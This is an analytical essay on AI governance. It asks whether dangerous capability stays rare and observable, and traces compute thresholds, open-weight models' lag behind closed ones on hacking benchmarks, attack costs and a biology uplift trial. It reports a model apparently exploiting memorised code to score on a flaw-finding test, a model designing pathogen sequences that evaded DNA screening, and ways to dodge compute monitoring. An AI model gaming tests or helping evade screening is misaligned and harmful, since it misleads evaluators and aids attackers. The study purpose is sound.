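# Is dangerous AI capability still rare, expensive, centralised and observable?

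## The four assumptions and the argument that rests on them

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies, norms and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with dangerous capability, which means an ability of an AI system that would let its user, or the system itself, cause large-scale harm. Examples are writing software that breaks into other people's computers and helping to make a biological weapon. Many proposals for controlling dangerous capability assume that it is rare, expensive, centralised and observable. They assume that a handful of companies create it, at great cost, in very large data centres that a government can find.

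In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind five American proposals. The two government proposals, a Californian bill and a congressional framework, treated the amount of computing that goes into a model as a proxy for its capability and risk. Those two and OpenAI's account of its own safety practice assumed that developers can stop their models from leaking. Narayanan and colleagues warn that if an assumption shared by several proposals is false, it could undermine entire governance frameworks.

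### Training, weights and inference

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are essentially very long lists of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers find good values for these numbers by training. The computer predicts, for example, the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. A further and usually far cheaper stage, post-training, then turns the raw model into something like a chatbot or a coding assistant.

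The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, remains the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. It gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Sastry and colleagues estimated in early 2024 that renting enough cloud capacity for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million.

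Inference is running a finished model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI arithmetic) to train, but a cluster of only a few to run. Inference still uses most of the world's AI computing because so many people use the same models.

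Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through an interface, where it can log requests, refuse them or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable disk.

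### Making the four properties testable

A capability is rare when few actors can obtain it, whether by training a suitable model, downloading one, renting access to one or stealing one. If a single company has built a model that can plan an attack on a power grid and has published the weights, the capability is common, even if few companies could have built it. One can test a claim of rarity by counting the actors who could get a model to do a given task by a given date.

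The cost of creating a model is separate from the cost of using it, and Barnett's GPU figures suggest that the two can differ by a factor of thousands. Someone who means harm will look for the cheapest route, which may be to adapt a model that others have paid for. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had tested at length before release.

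AI is centralised if few sites, suppliers and developers hold the means to produce it. These three numbers can differ widely, since one chip factory may supply a thousand data centres, and one data centre may rent its machines to hundreds of developers. The claim that "AI is centralised" can therefore be true or false only once it specifies whether it refers to sites, suppliers or developers.

A capability is observable when an outsider, such as a regulator or a rival state, can learn both that it exists and that somebody is using it. Outsiders can learn the first without the second. For example, a developer may announce exactly what its new model can do while outsiders don't know who is running a stolen copy.

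### The argument, premise by premise

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the name "Big Compute" to the view that powerful models come only out of large, costly and trackable clusters of chips. As an argument about danger it runs like this:

1. Dangerous capability takes very large inputs, above all training compute.
2. Those inputs sit in few places.
3. Outsiders can watch those places.
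4. So whoever watches a few actors covers the danger.

Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that as long as progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity, roughly predict what the next model could do, and put the burden of regulation on the few large companies best able to bear it. These advantages appealed to regulators and led to the compute thresholds in American and European rules, which attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

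Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for choosing to govern compute. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building, permits and a grid connection. It is excludable because a chip's holder can cut off other users, whereas a published algorithm stays available to everyone. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

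They also rated the other inputs to a model, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

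The column for the trained model deserves as much attention as the more often quoted column for compute, because the model is what does the harm, and it scores low on detectability. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators would struggle to find individual copies, because each runs on so little compute, and they therefore want oversight to begin at training.

The four reasons are about chips, so they support the four assumptions about capability only if two other claims are true. The first is the argument's opening claim, that dangerous capability takes a great many chips. The second, which the usual statement of the argument omits, is that the finished model stays where its developer made it.

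### What fails when one premise is false

If only the need for large inputs disappears, the big data centres are still few and inspectors still see everything in them, but the dangerous model comes out of a small cluster that nobody had a reason to inspect. Specialised models show that this is possible in principle. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, around a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. As algorithmic efficiency improves, general models also need less compute to reach a given performance. Barnett's limiting case is a catastrophically dangerous model that somebody can train on one consumer GPU. He thinks control through compute would likely be infeasible at that point.

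A developer can also often get more out of a finished model at inference, by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from better training methods, since there is no extra training for a monitor to detect. Barnett is less worried because, if a dangerous amount of inference takes a great deal of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored. *Small models, big threats* (2026) goes further than either. It calls compute alone an increasingly limited proxy for risk and suggests, among other things, testing directly for harmful abilities.

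Suppose instead that dangerous training still takes an enormous amount of computing, but the chips are spread across many sites. A developer could use distributed training, in which hardware at several sites works on one model, to stay below the size limit at every site. Or it could divide the job among several cloud companies so that each sees too little to report, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens to splitting up payments to evade money-laundering rules. The capability would still be expensive, but regulators would no longer have a short list of places to look. A government could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but the smaller the clusters, the harder and more intrusive the tracking becomes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the physical detectability of large training runs the "foundational premise" of the approach and warns that it could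 erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

Even large, concentrated inputs can be hard to observe. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most data centres that host AI work also host other work, so distinguishing the two depends on what the owner monitors and reports. The problem is worse between rival states, because neither will readily admit inspectors to a military site. Barnett's last resort is to power the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would lose all the economic benefit of running existing models. Short of that, a government that cannot see inside has to rely on honest reporting, even though the actors it most needs to know about have the least reason to report.

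Finally, the conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. A company could train a dangerous model in a vast, licensed and fully inspected facility, and then publish the weights or have them stolen. Anyone with a few GPUs could then run the model, and inspecting the facility would no longer contain the danger. Deleting the original would not help, because nobody could prove to another state that no copies survive. Barnett infers that a workable regime would most likely have to prevent such models from being trained at all. He also sorts these failures by how far governments could undo them. Tampering with monitors is reversible and distributed training is difficult to reverse, while algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are close to permanent.

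### The comparison with fissile material

Much of this thinking draws on the control of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to keep AI capabilities from rogue actors much as the Nonproliferation Treaty keeps fissile material from terrorists, and notes that large data centres hold most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues compare uranium, which is mined and then enriched, with chips, which are fabricated and then used for training. In both cases a scarce physical input passes through a slow and costly process that inspectors can follow. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

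The comparison has a small weakness and a large one. The small one is that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors do not pick them up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification may still be manageable if states focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

The main weakness of the parallel is that weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied at no cost and sent abroad in an afternoon. A stolen bomb design is useless without the enriched material, which inspectors guard, but someone who copies a set of weights has the finished product without paying for the training run. Sastry and colleagues recognise this too, and therefore press for strong security around weights and for controls that are in place before dangerous weights become widely available.

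### The frontier and the fixed level

"Dangerous capability is rare" can mean that frontier capability, whatever the most capable models of the day can do, stays scarce. It can also mean that a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to complete a particular simulated attack, stays scarce.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show with a very simple model why the two come apart. They write performance as

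p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute, fₕ gives the number of operations that money buys, and fₐ gives the performance p that those operations yield with the methods of the time. Both functions rise from year to year because chips get cheaper and methods get better. The investment needed for any given p therefore falls, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The p that any given investment buys also rises, for the largest spender as for everyone else, and they call this the performance effect. As long as there is no ceiling on performance, the big spenders keep their lead while the performance they have already achieved spreads to actors who spend less, a process called diffusion.

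Suppose a test requires a model to break into a particular simulated hospital network. In year 0 it costs $1 billion to train a model that passes, and only three companies can afford it. Better training methods then cut the cost tenfold every two years, so by year 4 a passing model costs $10 million and 300 organisations can afford one. Meanwhile, the three companies have kept spending, and their newest models can break into far better defended networks. There are still only three actors at the frontier in year 4, but 300 can now break into the hospital network. A rule that covers only training runs as large as those of year 0 would miss 297 of them. If one of the three companies had published its model's weights in year 1, others could have used that model without waiting for training costs to fall.

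The reverse can also happen. If progress stalls before any model passes the test, and dozens of companies then catch up with the leaders, the frontier will be crowded even though nobody has the capability that worried people.

Which claim matters depends on the harm. An attack good enough to breach the hospital's old software will work even if a better model exists elsewhere, unless somebody has already used that better model to repair the software. When damage depends on an absolute level of skill, we can infer very little about safety from evidence that three companies lead the field. The lead itself may matter more when two sides compete directly, as in trading.

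Sastry and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024, when they wrote that the compute needed for a "particular level" of capability would fall while the compute needed for a "frontier level" would rise. They suggest that controls on compute may therefore influence when certain capabilities become available, to whom and for what purpose, rather than whether they become available, and that society would have to use the extra time to prepare.

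## Rarity: how long advanced hacking ability stays in few hands

Hacking is the dangerous capability that researchers can measure best. They can give a model a flawed program or a simulated company network and check automatically whether its attack worked. Several institutes have run the same tests on closed and open-weight models, so researchers can estimate how long a given level of hacking ability stays rare before an open-weight model reaches it.

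### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and the first open-weight model to match it. To estimate it, testers run an open-weight model on a set of tasks, look for the earliest closed model with the same score, and subtract one release date from the other:

lag = t_open − t_closed(s)

Here s is the open-weight model's score, t_open is its release date, and t_closed(s) is the release date of the first closed model to score at least s. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model's score on one set of hacking tasks was closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the gap between the two releases at 4.3 months.

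How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the tasks tested and on which closed model counts as a match. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched it on hacking tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI places its score between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so a stricter standard for a match could put the lag at up to eight months. On tests that also covered coding, science and mathematics, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the same model about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

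CAISI combines its tests into a single scale, on which each model has an ability a and each task a difficulty d. The odds that the model solves the task are then roughly

10^((a − d)/400)

so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success on a given task. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave that model 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model correspond to about fourteen times the odds. To turn points into months, one looks along the trend line of American models for the date at which they had as many points as the open-weight model has now. A lag in months can therefore stay short while the difference in ability grows, if the leaders are improving quickly.

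In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag across many kinds of task at four months. An average like this is a poor guide to any particular danger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, but its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

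Tests on which every leading model scores near the maximum can't measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. On one set of high-school competition problems in mathematics, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2, 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5, which on its own would suggest no lag. On ExploitBench, a much harder test of hacking, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the best closed model in the comparison scored 57.2%.

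### The AISI study of July 2026

AISI has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023, and the July study was its first public estimate of the lag. The study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each checking one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would normally need to do them: 18 suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

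The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end without help. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. The research group Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months, which falls within AISI's newer estimate.

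The headline figure describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking, so DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged the frontier there by more than seven months. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is also fairly weak, since it rests on two new models and two overlapping spans of months.

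AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks than to the ranges because it has far more of them. A model that stalls halfway through a simulated attack may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan, and one cannot tell which from the record of steps. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It adds that its results are not evidence about capabilities other than hacking.

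The study also priced the attacks:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on the range | about $85 | about $85 | about $46 | $1.19 |
| One narrow task, compared with Opus 4.6 | – | $15.17 | $6.12 | – |
| One narrow task, compared with Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | – | – | $0.28 |

The figures for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. All prices are those the developers advertise, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, $85 would have bought one run with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but a patient attacker may care more about the best of 70 attempts than about the average one.

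### The jump in April

GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model that came just before a very large improvement. That improvement came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations that defend important software. The improvement was greatest in writing exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, to do something the program's owner never intended.

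ExploitBench measures this skill on 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 points as it moves from triggering the flaw to a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code inside V8. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic or with it, report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview produced a full exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws over several attempts. No other model they ran on the standard set-up produced any. On a broader test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

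Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. A four-month lag in June therefore meant that open-weight models had reached the level of Opus 4.6, at which full exploits were still almost out of reach. AISI warned in its study that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. On ExploitBench, the leading American models scored 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits for the 41 flaws, while the leading American models produced 20 on average. More than three months after Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model still lacked the ability that had worried Anthropic.

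The results were less comforting on the simulated network, where UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

How much a one-in-ten success rate matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. In the simulation, failure has no consequences, because the network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route through the network exists, and every run starts with the attacker already inside. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody directs it and gives it a way in. A competent security team could well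 notice the alarms from failed attempts and stop the attacker before an attempt succeeds.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, its set of simulated attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model to complete any of the attacks. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about security knowledge than reliability, meaning the ability to keep a long operation coherent and recover from setbacks. On Irregular's hardest test, open-ended research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

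### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at writing exploits. Z.ai acknowledged that once it published the weights, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

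Z.ai's own figures show again how much the lag depends on the test. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. On ExploitBench it came behind both. CyberGym alone would suggest that the lag had vanished. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* insists on separating the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. Finding a flaw helps attackers but also lets defenders repair it, whereas a working exploit brings an attacker much closer to doing damage.

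Anthropic then tested the model itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that openly available models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On a private Anthropic test of a similar skill, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6% and Kimi K3 in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

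Old, repaired flaws are an imperfect test because a model may have read about them in training. Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3 on software with unreported flaws. Over the course of a day, with less than an hour of human attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. This was a single demonstration directed by skilled people, so it gives no success rate, but memorised answers cannot easily explain the result.

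Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains commercially if customers think open-weight models are dangerous. It has also defended its restricted release of Mythos Preview partly by predicting that others would catch up. Its numbers therefore need independent checking, and outside evaluations have largely supported them. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of tests. CAISI is an American government body, so it is not neutral about Chinese companies, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured a high score in October.

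GLM-5.3 came out on 28 August, 143 days, or just under five months, after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected the process to take longer. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in the next 6 to 12 months, that is, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. If GLM-5.3 counts as such a model, it came 98 days after the forecast, about half the shortest time Anthropic had allowed.

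It is debatable whether this counts, because parity on ExploitBench is parity in only one skill, on one component of one browser. But CAISI's broader estimate of a four-month lag gives almost the same answer, since four months before the end of August is the end of April. Both methods indicate that the level of hacking ability reached in spring 2026 was openly available by the autumn.

By then the leading models had improved. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the leading American models scored 76.2% in the joint test later in July. In late October Irregular published results for GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks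 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that the tests were not identical. The ability to write a full browser exploit was no longer rare, but frontier capability still was.

### Why testers get different scores

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly missed this. On 2 October it reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, based on a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models. It then ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench in the same way, and the newer model did far worse than its predecessor, averaging 0.61 points out of 16. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the institute's findings, describes the sequence of events.

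The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks, largely because the set-up did not properly pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it between turns. After the institute changed three settings and reran both GLM models, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and produced working full exploits for seven flaws, with one attempt at each. Anthropic's rate of 50 in 410 would imply about five per round of 41, so the two results are reasonably consistent.

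Several organisations have by now run the same three models on the same 41 flaws. As percentages of the maximum, their scores are:

| | Japan, first set-up | Japan, corrected set-up | Other testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21.4% (CAISI), 24.4% (AISI and CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8% | 52.1% | about 54% (Z.ai), about 61% (CAISI, best of three attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | not rerun | 38.1% (CAISI) |

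The set-up changed GLM-5.2's score by a few points, but GLM-5.3 was the weakest model in the comparison under one set-up and the strongest under another. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show its full ability. Errors in elicitation nearly always make a model look less capable than it is, because a tester can easily miss an ability the model has but can hardly bring out one it lacks. As the Japanese institute points out, attackers can change the tools, information and instructions they give an open-weight model, so a low score under one set of conditions does not show that the ability is absent. For the same reason, lags measured shortly after a release are more likely to be too long than too short.

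Models' memory of the original code can, however, inflate their scores. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model was helped by original code it had reconstructed from memory. In some of these runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models. It distorts the measured lag between them only if one group remembers more than the other, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

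Testers also differ in how closely their tests match real conditions. The Japanese institute stresses that ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, whereas a real browser has further layers of protection around it. A full exploit in the test is therefore only one part of an attack on somebody's computer. This means that every model's score, including Mythos Preview's, shows less real-world hacking ability than it would if the test included those layers, but it has little effect on the number of months between models.

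Safeguards complicate the comparison in a way that matters more for policy. CAISI and AISI tested the closed American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capability. Members of the public cannot switch those safeguards off, and some of the models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. Users can, however, remove the safeguards on open-weight models. An outsider who wanted help with an attack in July 2026 could not simply use a closed model at its full measured strength, but from the end of August they could download GLM-5.3. Because GLM-5.3 was the best model available to such a person, its measured four-month lag behind the closed models made no practical difference to them.

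### The gap in November and the price of an attempt

In November the testing company Vals published a comparison of how well AI models could attack two simulated company networks. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported the results, citing WIRED. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a version of an OpenAI model open only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In some trials DeepSeek's model did as well or slightly better. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the attacker has to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and DeepSeek's met 21.

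The gap of eight percentage points is much smaller than the one AISI and CAISI found in July, but two networks are a small sample, and counting objectives gives credit for incomplete attacks. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, cautions that American laboratories may have stronger unreleased systems. If so, a lag calculated from release dates understates their technical lead. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it describes as a major advance in security research, but only selected customers can use it.

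Each attempt cost Vals about $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and between $17 and $46 with OpenAI's. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679, or about $17 per task. These sums are trivial compared with the salary of someone who can write a browser exploit, so price seems unlikely to keep the ability in few hands.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle for some people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Tom's Hardware objects that running a modified copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. That rules out someone with only a laptop, but not a group that can rent servers, as CAISI did to run GLM-5.2. Z.ai has also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. When Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, the model used them to build a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes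 of a researcher's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

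## Rarity where harm also needs a laboratory: biological weapons

A model that writes a software exploit has produced the thing that does the damage, but somebody still has to physically make a biological weapon. Millions of people could therefore have a model that knows all the relevant biology, while very few of them would be able to harm anyone with it.

### What a model can supply and what it cannot

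A language model can explain the scientific literature, draw up a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, cites experts who told the newspaper that information alone is not enough, because biological weapons also require specialised equipment and biological materials that are hard to obtain. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

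These physical needs limit how many people could make a weapon with a model's help, but that limit may be far above the number who could make one today. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country have basic laboratory skills and access to a laboratory, and that 100 of them also know enough biology to make a weapon. A model that gave the other 9,900 the missing knowledge would multiply the number of capable people by a hundred, though everyone else would still lack the skills or the laboratory. The protection from these physical needs therefore depends on how many people have the skills and access but not the knowledge.

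Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a great many people have the necessary laboratory skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures in weeks to months. In their view, only diagnosing undocumented failures takes years to learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone. But most of the argument depends on a further claim, that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. This is its weak point, because researchers can hardly publish a proof.

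Materials are a separate barrier, and governments can raise it without acting on the models themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* noted in November 2026 that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, but a capable model may help a customer evade this screening. In Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model of June 2026, the model produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens.

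None of these barriers does much against a government that has its own laboratories and scientists. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

### A trial with novices

The best evidence on how much a chatbot helps a beginner comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,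 with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Each person worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff taught safety but no techniques, and set goals without saying how to reach them. Three of the five tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three stood in for the core work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

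Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded at this about six days sooner. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

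Too few people finished the core tasks for the comparison to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate handicap and with more than a doubling, but make a tenfold gain very unlikely.

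The low success rates support the idea of a physical barrier. More than nine in ten people in each group failed, despite having two months in a stocked laboratory. But more than half of those with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Jia and colleagues seem to be right about that skill, at least.

The participants' lack of practice may also explain less of the failure than the original analysis suggested. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, which begins with choosing pieces, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the group with models as having asked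 for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a technique that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

That figure may overstate how well people do the bench work, since those who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. It still shows that bad advice caused part of the failure, and newer models give better advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and they handle badly worded questions better. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with those models, so it is unknown how many more novices would now succeed.

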